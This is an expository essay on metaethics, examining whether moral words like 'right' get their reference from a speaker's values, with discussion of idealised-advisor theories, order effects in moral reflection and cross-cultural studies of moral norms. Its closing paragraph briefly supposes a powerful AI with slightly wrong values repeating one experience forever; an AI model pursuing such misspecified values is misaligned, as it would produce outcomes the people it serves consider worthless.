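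The indexical theory and the two-claim reading of Yudkowsky give the same results in the table but differ on what speakers have to know. According to Dreier, the character of a word is what someone has to know in order to understand it. So if "right" is an indexical, a competent speaker should grasp, at least implicitly, that its content depends on who is speaking, as everyone does with "I". Many people who use "right" fluently would deny that it works like this. The two-claim reading doesn't require them to know it, because people can use a word without knowing what fixes its referent, as they did with "water" for centuries. This is an advantage, but the reading has the drawback of implying that Ana speaks a slightly different language after the pill, even though she might notice no change in her English.

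### Changing everyone's values

A theorist could replace the individual speaker with a group. In *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. His theory is about value in general, and Smith (1989), who was developing a theory of rightness for the same symposium, noted that the two theories didn't compete.

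Lewis leaves several parts of the definition open, including who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. If "we" are a large group, one person taking the pill may not change what is valuable. But Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, identifies a recurring problem for such theories, which is what to say if the group's members have different dispositions.

Appealing to a larger group also doesn't keep right and wrong fixed if everyone's values change at once. Suppose something in the air made everybody value cruelty, even under ideal conditions. A rigidified version of the theory could hold that cruelty still wouldn't be a value, because "value" refers to what we are actually disposed to value, with the air as it is. Lewis denies that different dispositions would have made different things values, but he adds, "Not quite – but it comes too close for comfort."

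Someone could understandably remain uncomfortable even with a rigidified theory, which fixes the referent of "value" by our actual dispositions, because the same theory would protect cruel people's values from ours. They could have a word that they used exactly as we use "value", with its referent fixed by their own dispositions. Using that word, they could truly say that kindness wouldn't be a value even if everybody were disposed to value it.

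In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) discusses accounts on which an act is wrong if certain beings would disapprove of it under certain conditions, and he thinks the rigid ones are more objective than they look. A rigid account assesses every act by the reactions of one fixed set of beings, at a fixed time and in a fixed possible world. This avoids the problem of "depraved reactions" that arises when the relevant beings are the agent's own society at the time. On that view, torture for fun becomes permissible whenever a change in the atmosphere makes the society approve of it.

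But Vallentyne argues that once the reactions are fixed, they serve only to pick out some attribute of acts, such as failing to maximise happiness. Wrongness would then be that attribute, just as water is H₂O, and would have no necessary connection with disapproval. He concludes that a rigid account is a form of objectivism.

His argument relies on treating attributes as identical if they necessarily occur together. On this test, "favoured by the values Ana actually has" and "scoring above zero by 3w + h" stand for the same attribute. The repaired version of Ord's formula would also stand for the same attribute as Yudkowsky's function if the two agreed about every act in every situation. Vallentyne acknowledges that there are finer ways of distinguishing attributes, on which being green and heavy is different from being heavy and green. Yudkowsky needs a finer distinction of this kind to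 say that the repaired formula still gives the wrong meaning.

Vallentyne also counts an account as rigid if the dispositions of the speaker's society at the time she makes a claim fix what her word refers to. That account is objective in the sense that the truth of Ana's claim doesn't depend on the attitudes of the people she describes. But if a change in the atmosphere altered her society's dispositions before she spoke, the new dispositions would fix what her word refers to, and "Torture for fun is permissible" could be true as she uses it.

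### Whether a fixed referent avoids relativism

When readers told Yudkowsky that his view was still a form of relativism, he denied it. He said a relativist would claim that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them, while his view implies that it would still be wrong. One reader had asked why we should do what we prefer and not what the Babyeaters prefer, and suggested the only answer was "because that's what we prefer". Yudkowsky answered that children should live and be happy, a reason that doesn't refer to human preferences.

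He was distinguishing the cause of an action from its justification. People save babies partly because their brains respond to certain reasons, but those reasons are about the babies. Someone else in these discussions compared this to a calculator. It is a fact about the calculator that it is computing 1234 × 5678, but not that the answer is 7,006,652.

One critic agreed that changing human beings wouldn't change what "right" refers to, but still thought the view was relativist. He argued that there are many possible functions for judging acts, and that Yudkowsky had singled out this one because human brains happen to compute something like it. Programmers could write it into a machine without mentioning human beings, but they would have to look at their own brains to decide what to write. The critic considered morality relative because there is no neutral way to persuade every agent, and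 no argument would persuade a Babyeater or a Pebblesorter to care about the function's result.

Another reader thought that the disagreement was largely about the word "morality". Yudkowsky says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have". This seems at least partly correct, because both sides can accept every entry in the fixed-referent half of the table. Yudkowsky is concerned with what happens along a row, and his critic with the differences between rows.

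Yudkowsky's view offers some comfort to someone who fears that cruelty would be right in a society that enjoyed it, because it implies that she is correct when she says cruelty would still be wrong there. But she may also want to tell the members of that society that they are wrong by a standard that their own word "right" refers to, and a fixed referent doesn't entitle her to say this. Yudkowsky avoids relativism if it means that wanting something can make it right. But speaker-fixed reference is a form of relativism, whether or not the referent is rigid, if relativism means that people with different values can use "right" for different standards and that nothing beyond those values privileges any one standard.

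The rows would differ less if the speaker's species determined what the word refers to. *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics*, a reader's summary, uses a function V that takes a species and, optionally, an individual. Without an individual specified, V returns primality for Pebblesorters and morality for humans. The reader wouldn't consider morality subjective even if V returned something else for Alice, a particular human. Ana's word would then still refer to the human standard after she took the pill, so she could follow her new values perfectly and still be wrong. But she might have no motive to do what she correctly called right, which is the result Dreier's theory was designed to avoid. The Pebblesorters would also still have their own row.

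### Whether preferences should fix the referent at all

The philosopher who restated Yudkowsky's view as two claims made a more basic objection. He thought it equally implausible that "right" means "what I want" and that it means "promotes X, Y and Z" because I want X, Y and Z. He argued that people who ask what is right are trying to conform to a standard outside themselves, so their preferences shouldn't help determine which standard it is. He had separate objections about disagreement and infallibility, but this one would apply even if everyone had the same values and knew exactly what they were.

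A defender of Yudkowsky replied that nobody could satisfy this demand, because the only information about morality in the universe is in the minds of complex agents such as human beings, and other possible minds don't contain it. The philosopher answered that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory. If moral words are meant to refer to a standard independent of anyone's desires, and there isn't one, we should conclude that nothing is right and that every entry in the table is false.

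The defender's argument also doesn't show that what people want fixes the referent of "right". Even if everything that fixes the referent is in human minds, the relevant fact about those minds might be how a community uses the word, as with "rubber".

Another participant doubted that a standard of reasonableness independent of an agent's goals had any use. He imagined building an agent that wants to write the first 1,000 Fibonacci numbers, except the 137th, in mile-high digits on the Moon. We could tell the agent that the omission is arbitrary, but it would have no reason to listen, since listening wouldn't further its goals. The philosopher said that he meant "irrational" as a criticism similar to "crazy" or "foolish", which can apply to someone who pursues his goals efficiently. He wasn't predicting that such an agent would change its mind.

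The example shows that a standard can fail to motivate an agent, but the standard could still exist and the agent's words could still refer to it. Someone may not care whether a number is prime and still use "prime" correctly. But the philosopher has to explain what connects "right" to an outside standard if people's preferences don't. An error theorist has less to explain, only what people are trying to refer to, but has to give up the claim that murder is wrong.

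The philosopher also mentioned an argument that goes back to G. E. Moore. For any natural property, such as promoting what Ana values, we can agree that an act has the property and still sensibly ask whether the act is good, which suggests that goodness is not a natural property. Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same unstated computation. If we could write out the computation in full and substitute it for both expressions, the question would be like asking why 4 = 4. The question seems open because nobody can write out the computation.

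This explains how the question could seem open even if the two are identical, just as people could wonder whether the Morning Star was the Evening Star. But it assumes that Ana's word refers to the computation in her head, which is the point in dispute. Suppose she is holding the pill and wonders whether V_A is a better standard than V_B. If her "better" refers to V_A, the answer is yes, but Ben, whose "better" refers to V_B, would get the opposite answer just as easily. Ana may object that she was asking something else. Yudkowsky can reply that her question has no other content, except perhaps about what she would value after hearing more arguments. His opponent will take her objection as evidence that her values never determined what her word refers to.

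## How a speaker can be wrong about what the word refers to

Yudkowsky holds that Ana can be mistaken about what is right even though "right" refers to V_A when she uses it. Richard Chappell, the philosopher who restated Yudkowsky's view as two claims, objected that it seems to rule out such mistakes, since a speaker would only have to consult her own values to know what is right. His example was Bob, who says that abortion is wrong. Chappell said that, on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's claim is true exactly when Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion, and we may suppose that they do. Yudkowsky's reply, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, rejects the supposition because Bob has no direct access to what his own morality implies.

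### A specification that has to be worked out

Yudkowsky thinks of Bob's morality as a compact specification from which verdicts follow, not a list of Bob's current opinions, so Bob can believe that abortion is wrong and be mistaken. Yudkowsky compares the specification to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a short table of rules for writing symbols on a tape. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, so twelve rules describe it completely, but it writes about 4.640 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it halts. Someone could know all twelve rules without knowing what they lead to. Bob knows even less, because he can't read his own rules.

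Yudkowsky describes several ways Bob could be wrong about abortion. One is a factual mistake, such as believing that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting it might change Bob's verdict but not his terminal values, just as a man who learned that penicillin is harmful would still want his sister to live.

Bob could also have generalised badly from his own values. If he was confused about consciousness when he formed his idea of a person, he may have defined personhood in terms of "the beginning of life" or "the human kind". With a better understanding, he wouldn't have done so, and he would state different rules about which things matter for their own sake. Yudkowsky treats the new rules as a better description of what Bob's morality implied all along. A critic could say instead that Bob's terminal values have changed.

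Bob's judgement may be affected by influences he would disown. Suppose his parents raised him as a Christian, and he now thinks that his upbringing shouldn't affect his moral views. Without his noticing, it may still affect how he weighs the considerations for and against abortion. Something similar could happen to Ben. V_B gives the doctor's white lie a score of −1, but if Ben's childhood deference to doctors adds 2 points without his knowledge, he will arrive at 1 and call the lie right, which is a mistake by his own standard. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word for what his morals are.

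Finally, Bob could have a false theory of metaethics. He may believe that what God says determines what is right, and that God prohibits abortion in the Bible. Yudkowsky thinks this gives Bob moral rules he wouldn't accept if he knew the truth about the universe. But Bob thinks he is talking about what God forbids. If his word does refer to that, and there is no God, then he is wrong about God and not about his own values. Yudkowsky's description therefore assumes that Bob's word refers to something in Bob, even if Bob thinks it refers to something else.

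The Turing machine's rules determine every step, so they determine what it will write. But a brain has no rules that distinguish a person working out her values from a person changing them. So if Ana's word "morality" refers to her values after correction, a theorist has to specify which corrections count.

### The fully informed advisor and the fully rational self

More information often seems to improve what people want. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) gives the example of a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns it contains poison.

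The philosopher Peter Railton built a theory of what is good for a person on this idea. In an example from *Moral Realism* (1986), Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but clear liquids would help him more. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids, so they are good for him. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) that Lonnie can discover this by trial and error. He might drink clear liquids by chance, feel better, and gradually come to want them when he is ill.

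The informed Lonnie matters for what he would want the actual Lonnie to do, rather than for what he would do himself. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 illustrates why with someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't, because she would already know.

Michael Smith's theory concerns moral rightness, whereas Railton's definition covers only what is good for someone. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, summarises Smith's analysis as being about what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Applied to Ana, the two definitions are roughly these:

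- Railton: X is good for Ana if she would want her actual self to want X, were she fully informed and free of errors in reasoning.
- Smith: it is right for Ana to do something if she would want her actual self to do it, were she fully rational.

Railton and Smith also differ on what counts as an error. For Railton, being rational means pursuing one's ends efficiently. According to *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008), Smith also requires a rational agent to make her desires systematically justifiable. Suppose Ana wants comfort for dying patients in her own ward but not in the next one, and no false belief explains the difference. Railton's definition gives her no clear reason to change, since she can pursue this odd end efficiently. Under Smith's definition, a fully rational Ana would ask what justifies the distinction and give it up when she found nothing.

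Smith's definition therefore allows Ana to be wrong about more things, including what she values for its own sake, but it requires a stronger notion of rationality. Hills denies that rational deliberation has to include this search for systematic justification. Copp denies that what we have reason to do is what we would want if we were fully rational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his book *The Moral Problem* was wrong about whether and how we can use reasoning to criticise intrinsic desires. He now looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

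The philosopher David Enoch also challenges both theories by asking why anyone who grounds value in desires should correct those desires at all. Cleaning a watch can make it more accurate because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and cleaning the watch would be pointless. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of the options they are choosing between. When we test which ice cream someone likes best, we clean her palate between flavours, even though only her own liking makes one her favourite. This is a good reason to inform Ana before consulting her values, but less clearly a reason to make her more consistent or sympathetic, since neither change necessarily teaches her more about her options.

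### Whether there is one informed standpoint

Knowing everything about a life may require knowing what it is like to live it. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers people choosing between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. Whichever they choose, they will come to value some of what it offers. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that no single advisor could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To do so, the advisor would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference for either.

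Norlin replies that this makes such an advisor hard to imagine but doesn't show that she is impossible. He adds that the theory could require only what the person is capable of knowing. But if Ana couldn't understand some kind of suffering, that limitation would then help determine what her "right" refers to.

Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. A person who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to care how they feel, while an advisor who fully understood their discomfort would need that empathy. The advisor's recommendations might matter no more to the actual person than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would matter to someone who hates chocolate. This is awkward for speaker-fixed reference, which ties "right" to what the speaker values. Correcting Ana's values more thoroughly lets her be wrong about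 more, but weakens the reason for calling the corrected values her own.

Sobel criticised full-information theories in 1994, and crazy88 and a co-author summarise his objections. One is that there are "too many voices". Ana's outlook changes over time, so there is a different informed Ana for each moment of her life, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against another.

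Sobel's other objections concern an advisor who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it to approach the next without bias, and recovers all her memories at the end. Remembering a life might be too unlike living it for her to judge it fairly, and the process might drive her insane. She might also find the actual person's life so limited by comparison that she would recommend death. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

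The post by crazy88 considers replacing the single advisor with a parliament in which versions of a person, developed from different starting times, vote and bargain. It defends this as a way to estimate what someone values, but allows that the parliament may fail to explain what makes something valuable. That limits the parliament's use for a theory of reference, which has to specify what is being estimated.

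Even without multiple lives or memory loss, information can change someone in ways that are hard to classify as correction or corruption. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a robot that stores its instruction to maximise paperclips in a particular slot. We could give the robot more knowledge and check that the instruction in the slot hadn't changed. He assumes that humans have no such slot, so we can't hold their values fixed while we improve everything else. He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might see it as brainwashing before she reads it and as a revelation afterwards. Carlsmith asks whether her idealised self should have read the novel, and finds no obvious answer.

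### Two arguments in two orders

He also suggests that someone who learns the same things in a different order could end up with different values. A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose that Ana, as a medical student, gives welfare and honesty equal weight, so her standard is 2w + 2h. She will hear two arguments:

- The argument from comfort describes a dying patient whose last weeks were calm because of a lie. It concludes that welfare deserves three times as much weight as honesty, and it persuades Ana if she already gives welfare at least as much weight as honesty.
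- The argument from trust describes a patient who finds that everyone around her has been managing what she believes. It concludes that honesty deserves three times as much weight as welfare, and it persuades Ana if she already gives honesty at least as much weight as welfare.

Her standard then changes as follows:

Comfort, then trust: 2w + 2h → 3w + h → 3w + h

Trust, then comfort: 2w + 2h → w + 3h → w + 3h

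In each case, the first argument persuades the student, and she then gives the other consideration too little weight for the second argument to persuade her. Both results are stable, since hearing either argument again changes nothing. She ends up with V_A or with Ben's V_B depending on the order in which she hears the arguments, even though the arguments and the facts she knows are the same.

If the student's "right" refers to the standard she would have after hearing every argument, it has no unique referent, because there are two such standards and her present values don't favour either. Her present values are coherent, since the standard 2w + 2h gives every act a definite score. The conflict appears only when we try to correct that standard.

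Even if she heard both arguments before changing her mind, at equal weights both would persuade her, and they would change her standard in opposite ways. If she split the difference, she would keep her original standard, which is a third result. The table gives the scores for the four acts considered earlier.

| Act | Comfort first | Trust first | Split the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
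| Kind truth | 4 | 4 | 4 | right every time |
| White lie | 5 | −1 | 2 | varies |
| Cruel lie | −4 | −4 | −4 | not right every time |
| Painful truth | −2 | 2 | 0 | varies |

The model shows only that order can matter, which is all Carlsmith claims. How much it matters for real people is an empirical question.

### Choosing a procedure or doing without one

A theorist could restore a single referent by choosing one procedure, but would need a reason for the choice. If the reason has nothing to do with Ana's attitudes, her values alone no longer determine what she refers to. If the reason is that she currently prefers this procedure, then, as Carlsmith points out, that preference can't be corrected. She may also have no preference among procedures, or conflicting ones.

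Appealing to the preferences she would have after correction is circular. Each of her two possible later selves can endorse the order that produced it, just as Ana could defend the pill after taking it. Carlsmith notes more generally that a procedure, even brainwashing, can easily produce someone who approves of it.

A parliament of the two later selves has a similar problem. Adding their scores gives 4w + 4h, and the painful truth scores 0, so it isn't right. Doubling all of V_B's scores would change none of its verdicts, but the total would become 5w + 7h, and the painful truth would score 2 and become right. To combine the two standards, we need a common scale, which neither of them provides.

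Another remedy is to count a moral claim as true only if it holds on every acceptable path. This remedy can also be used when a speaker's present values are incoherent. The acts marked "varies" in the table then get no verdict, but a speaker can still be wrong about many others. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those selves disagreed about much else.

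Oddly, this remedy makes "either the white lie or the painful truth is right" true, because one or the other is right in every column of the table, but it makes neither "the white lie is right" nor "the painful truth is right" true. It also requires a list of acceptable paths, which should exclude the murder pill, though it is less obvious whether it should exclude the novel that turns people into egoists. Adding a path can make a true or false claim neither true nor false, but never the reverse, so a long list could leave very few moral claims true or false.

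A third response is to accept that the word is indeterminate. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes, and a reader of the post on ideal advisors argued that a good theory of heaps of sand should be vague too. Carlsmith is sympathetic to tolerating some indeterminacy, but he adds that where the procedures diverge, Ana has to decide what to value and can't simply discover it. On this view, the student can be wrong about the cruel lie but not about whether the white lie is right, because that question has no determinate answer.

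Speaker-fixed reference fits best with counting only what holds on every acceptable path and treating the rest as indeterminate, because the speaker's values can't settle which path to use. How serious the indeterminacy is depends on how often the paths agree. If they differ only about a few white lies, it is no more of a problem for "right" than for "bald", but if they differ about most of what Ana cares about, her word barely has a referent.

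### Whether someone's deepest values could be wrong

Chappell also objected that if "right" refers to whatever Ana's corrected values favour, she can know without investigating the world that her fundamental values, the ones that remain after correction, are right. He found even this limited infallibility implausible. A reader replied that people know themselves imperfectly, so they can be mistaken about what their terminal values are.

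The reply works for ordinary moral claims. Compare two things that Ana might say:

- "What my corrected values favour is right."
- "Sparing dying people distress is right."

If she knows how her word gets its referent, she can know the first a priori. But she can't know the second unless she also knows what her corrected values favour, and she could be wrong about that in any of the ways Bob could. Similarly, a man who uses Kripke's stick to fix the length that "metre" refers to still has to measure his desk to find out how many metres long it is.

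Chappell's objection, however, was about fundamental values, where self-knowledge doesn't help. Most speakers have no theory of how "right" gets its referent, so they may not know that their corrected values are right. But if speaker-fixed reference is correct, those values still can't be wrong. Indeterminacy doesn't change this, since the first sentence is true on every path.

One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Most people would take him to be worried that he might be evil at heart. But if his word "right" refers to what his idealised self would value, he can't correctly call that self's values wrong. Either the procedure that produced that self was faulty, or his horror is mistaken.

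Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject his idealised self. That seems sensible, but if rejecting it can change what "right" refers to for him, his idealised values didn't fix the referent. A defender of speaker-fixed reference can point out that Ana could still truly call Voldemort's values wrong, because her word refers to her own corrected values. But the friend's worry was that Voldemort's values would be wrong in his own sense of the word.

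## How alike people's values must be, and how alike they are

If Ana's "right" refers to what her corrected values favour, and Ben's refers to what his favour, then whether they mean the same thing is partly an empirical question about what they value and would come to value. It also depends on how alike two people's values must be for their words to have the same referent, which we can't find out by surveying people.

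### Conditions for a shared referent

The strictest condition is that two people's value structures be identical. The weights could differ in overall scale, but the proportions between them would have to match exactly. Probably no two people meet this condition, in which case everyone means something slightly different by moral words.

A looser condition is that the structures are close enough to give the same verdict on the case at hand. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines Bob and Sally arguing about abortion with unusual philosophical care. Bob is willing to treat their question as shared if their meanings are "similar up to the third decimal place", or similar enough in the relevant respects to give similar answers on this issue. Sally agrees to talk that way until proven otherwise, but points out that they could be wrong about meaning the same thing.

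This is a sensible way to conduct an argument, but closeness can't be what makes two referents the same. If Ana's word refers to the same thing as Cara's, and Cara's to the same thing as Ben's, then Ana's refers to the same thing as Ben's. Closeness doesn't carry over in this way. If a thousand people stood in a line from Ana to Ben, each giving honesty slightly more weight than the person before, all the neighbours would be close even though Ana and Ben were not. The condition also makes sharing a referent depend on the topic. Ana and Ben both score the kind truth at 4, so they would share a referent while discussing it but not while discussing the white lie.

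Alternatively, two speakers might share a referent if idealisation would lead them to the same standard. This fits Yudkowsky's account best, because there "right" already refers to the standard a speaker would reach after hearing every argument. Ana and Ben could then mean the same thing despite their present differences, while two people who agree now could mean different things if the arguments would eventually lead them to different standards.

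### What ordinary agreement reveals

Ana and Ben agree about kind truths and cruel lies because both give welfare and honesty some positive weight. Any two people who do so would agree about such acts, since for any positive weights p and q, pw + qh is positive when w and h are both positive and negative when both are negative. Agreement about such acts shows only that both people count welfare and honesty as good.

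Acts that set the two against each other are more informative. Let r = p/q, the number of times more heavily someone weighs welfare than honesty. For Ana r is 3, and for Ben it is 1/3. Each verdict puts a limit on r:

- The kind truth (w = 1, h = 1) is right whatever r is.
- The white lie (w = 2, h = −1) is right only if r is above 1/2.
- The painful truth (w = −1, h = 1) is right only if r is below 1.
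- The forged test results (w = 2, h = −5) are right only if r is above 2.5.

We can also calculate how often Ana and Ben would disagree by treating their weights as two arrows, (3, 1) and (1, 3). The cosine of the angle between the arrows is 6/10, so the angle is about 53 degrees. If acts were spread evenly over all directions of w and h, Ana and Ben would reach different verdicts on 53/180 of them, or about 30%. If instead only one act in twenty set welfare against honesty, and those acts were spread evenly over the possible conflicts, they would disagree on about 3% of all acts. They could easily attribute those few disagreements to different beliefs about the facts.

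### The psychological unity of humankind

Biology gives a reason to expect people's values to be alike. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the members of a sexually reproducing species must share their complex adaptations, which are features, such as wings, that need many genes working together. Suppose that gene B is useful only to animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, most animals with B gain nothing from it, so natural selection favours B only weakly until A is nearly universal.

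Sexual reproduction also shuffles genes in every generation. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each one independently occurs in a tenth of the population, the chance that an animal has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even if each gene occurs in nine-tenths of the population, the chance is 0.9⁶, about 53%, so nearly half the animals would lack the adaptation. Birds of the same species can therefore differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings. Yudkowsky allows for differences between the sexes and for single mutations that disable an adaptation. He applies the same reasoning to the brain, and points out that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

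Some readers thought he had overstated the genetics. One pointed out that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it. Selection for B would be a fifth as strong, which might be enough. Selection can also preserve variety when a gene is useful only while it is rare, as with some genes for resisting disease. Another reader suspected that several human personality types persist in this way. Sotala (2010), in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, reports the argument of a popular book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but hold that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

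Even if the genetics is right, the argument is about machinery, and the same machinery can have different settings in different people. Ana and Ben can both have whatever a brain needs to care about distress and honesty and still weigh them differently, because the weights 3 and 1 are more like the smoothness of feathers than like wings. A defender of Yudkowsky on LessWrong once described people who disagree about whether anger is blameworthy as relying on the same intuitions to different degrees, and concluded that their differences weren't deep. But V_A and V_B also contain the same two considerations in different strengths, and they lead to opposite verdicts on the white lie.

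People with identical brains can also value different things. Two mothers with identical brains may each value her own child's survival for its own sake, but one child is Tom and the other is Lucy. If there is medicine for only one child, the mothers' values favour different acts. If "right" refers to everything a speaker values for its own sake, including the good of her own family, then it refers to different things for the two mothers.

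The argument doesn't cover culture either. Yudkowsky told one reader that it applies to genes but not to ideas, because people can make many coordinated changes to ideas and artefacts at once. Another reader suspected that the post was leading up to a claim that human morality is more or less objective, but Yudkowsky denied this. The same reader observed that people may be almost identical compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously by human standards. The argument gives us good reason to think that no human community consists of Pebblesorters, but it doesn't establish whether Ana and Ben share a referent.

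### The psychopath's pill

Psychopaths, who lack ordinary concern for others, are an obvious challenge to the idea that "morality" refers to the same thing for all human beings. According to Yudkowsky, a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with other people if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that cured him. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if someone told him his ability to care about others was neurologically damaged.

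This applies the endpoint condition to a hard case. Ana's present values condemn becoming a murderer, so she refuses the pill that would make her one. The psychopath who accepts the cure already has values that favour becoming someone who cares about others, so even before he takes it, his word "right" may refer to the same thing as other people's.

But he might want the cure only because he is lonely or keeps going to prison. If he would be just as happy with a pill that made him popular and law-abiding without making him care about anyone, his willingness to take the cure shows only that he values those benefits. It is also unclear what "fully informed" includes. If he has to know what caring about someone feels like, informing him may require giving him some of the concern that the cure was supposed to supply, and it would then be less surprising that he agreed to take it.

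Yudkowsky concedes that some psychopaths might refuse even in principle. If a speaker's own values fix what "right" refers to, such a person's "right" refers to something different from other people's. In the comments on a later essay by Carlsmith, one reader estimated, without citing evidence, that about 1% of people have a purely transactional attitude to others. Another didn't expect a psychopath to want only paperclips after reflection, but also didn't expect to be happy in a world that the psychopath's considered values ranked highly. A third thought that much of Yudkowsky's metaethics makes sense only if differences between human brains, except perhaps those of psychopaths, don't affect where ideal reflection leads, and considered that assumption false.

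### What people approve of in different societies

Researchers have used anthropologists' records to test a more modest claim, that people everywhere approve of the same kinds of behaviour. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) predicted that every society would regard seven kinds of cooperation as morally good. They took a stratified random sample of 60 well-documented societies from six regions and collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources. Two of the researchers recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

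Of the 962 moral evaluations in the final data, 961 were positive. The exception was an anthropologist's report that the Chuuk admired open theft as a display of dominance. In seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, people approved of respecting property. The table gives the share of societies in which the researchers found each value.

| Value | Example of what the coders looked for | Share of the 60 societies |
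|---|---|---|
| Property | not stealing from one's own group | 90% |
| Family | caring for a frail relative | 78% |
| Group loyalty | going to war to defend one's group | 73% |
| Reciprocity | returning a favour | 72% |
| Respect for superiors | obeying those higher in a hierarchy | 58% |
| Bravery | risking oneself to help others | 53% |
| Fairness | dividing a disputed resource instead of fighting over it | 15% |

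A low figure means that the texts didn't mention the value, not that a society rejected it. The coders' initial agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For fairness it was 0.14, largely because the third coder had included sharing in general. But the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph counted as positive at all, never about whether it was positive or negative, so the low agreement doesn't seriously threaten the main result. A greater concern is that merely mentioning "property rights" was enough for a positive score.

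The study measures anthropologists' reports of the norms that a society expresses, not what individuals believe, let alone what they value for its own sake. People may praise repaying debts, for example, because they want others to lend to them. None of the seven categories is specifically for honesty or the relief of suffering, so even a perfect result wouldn't address the case of the doctor's lie.

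In terms of the model, Curry and colleagues found evidence that people give each of the seven values a positive weight, as Ana and Ben both do with welfare and honesty, but not evidence of how large the weights are. To learn that, we would need to know what people say when the values conflict. The researchers came across 18 further cases of conflict, nine of them between helping one's family and helping one's group, but the texts described these conflicts without presenting one value as good and the other as bad.

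Agreement about a general value can also hide disagreement about acts. The same paper cites earlier work which found that vengeance by a kin group was considered legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. The researchers classify revenge as a form of reciprocity. So two societies may both approve of reciprocity while disagreeing about whether a man should avenge his brother.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to another 196 societies, for a total of 256, by having a computer count words. They began with a list of 371 words and phrases for upholding the seven values and 148 for violating them, added related words from a lexical database, and removed false matches by hand. Again they found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations between regions and between ways of making a living. They also report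 that the computer's results matched the earlier hand-coding well enough to validate the method. But word frequency is a poor measure of how much people care about a value. An anthropologist may write about property often because the people she studies care deeply about it, or because theft is common among them.

Both studies depend on the same archive. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), a study of belief in supernatural punishment, warns that databases of coded ethnography suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The stratified sample of 60 societies partly answers the complaint about sampling. Starting from a fixed list of values is another limitation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) objects that the theory behind these studies neglects disgust and concerns about purity, which Curry and colleagues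 left out because they saw no clear connection with cooperation. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West, so it derives its categories from traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment. Two societies could share all seven cooperative values and disagree radically about food, sex or the treatment of the dead.

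The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, comes closer to measuring weights. Website visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group of mostly Latin American ones. We would expect this pattern if people shared many considerations and weighed them differently. However, the experiment recorded what self-selected internet users said about imaginary crashes, and it can't separate terminal from instrumental values. Someone may spare a child because she values youth for its own sake, or because the child has more years left to live.

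### Whether reflection brings people together

All of these studies concern what people approve of now, while the endpoint condition concerns what they would value after idealisation, when they might agree more. Many moral views depend on false beliefs, and people who lost those beliefs might have less to argue about. A commenter on LessWrong also suggested that abstract moral theories are mostly rationalisations. People who disagree in a survey about endangering one person to save ten might act much more alike if they had to make such decisions regularly, and they might then revise their theories to match.

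Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He points to a tension in Yudkowsky's thinking. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could produce a worthless future. His example is an agent with every human value except the dislike of boredom, which might repeat a single ideal experience forever. But some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. If they still accepted these things after reflection, their ideal future would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as the AI's.

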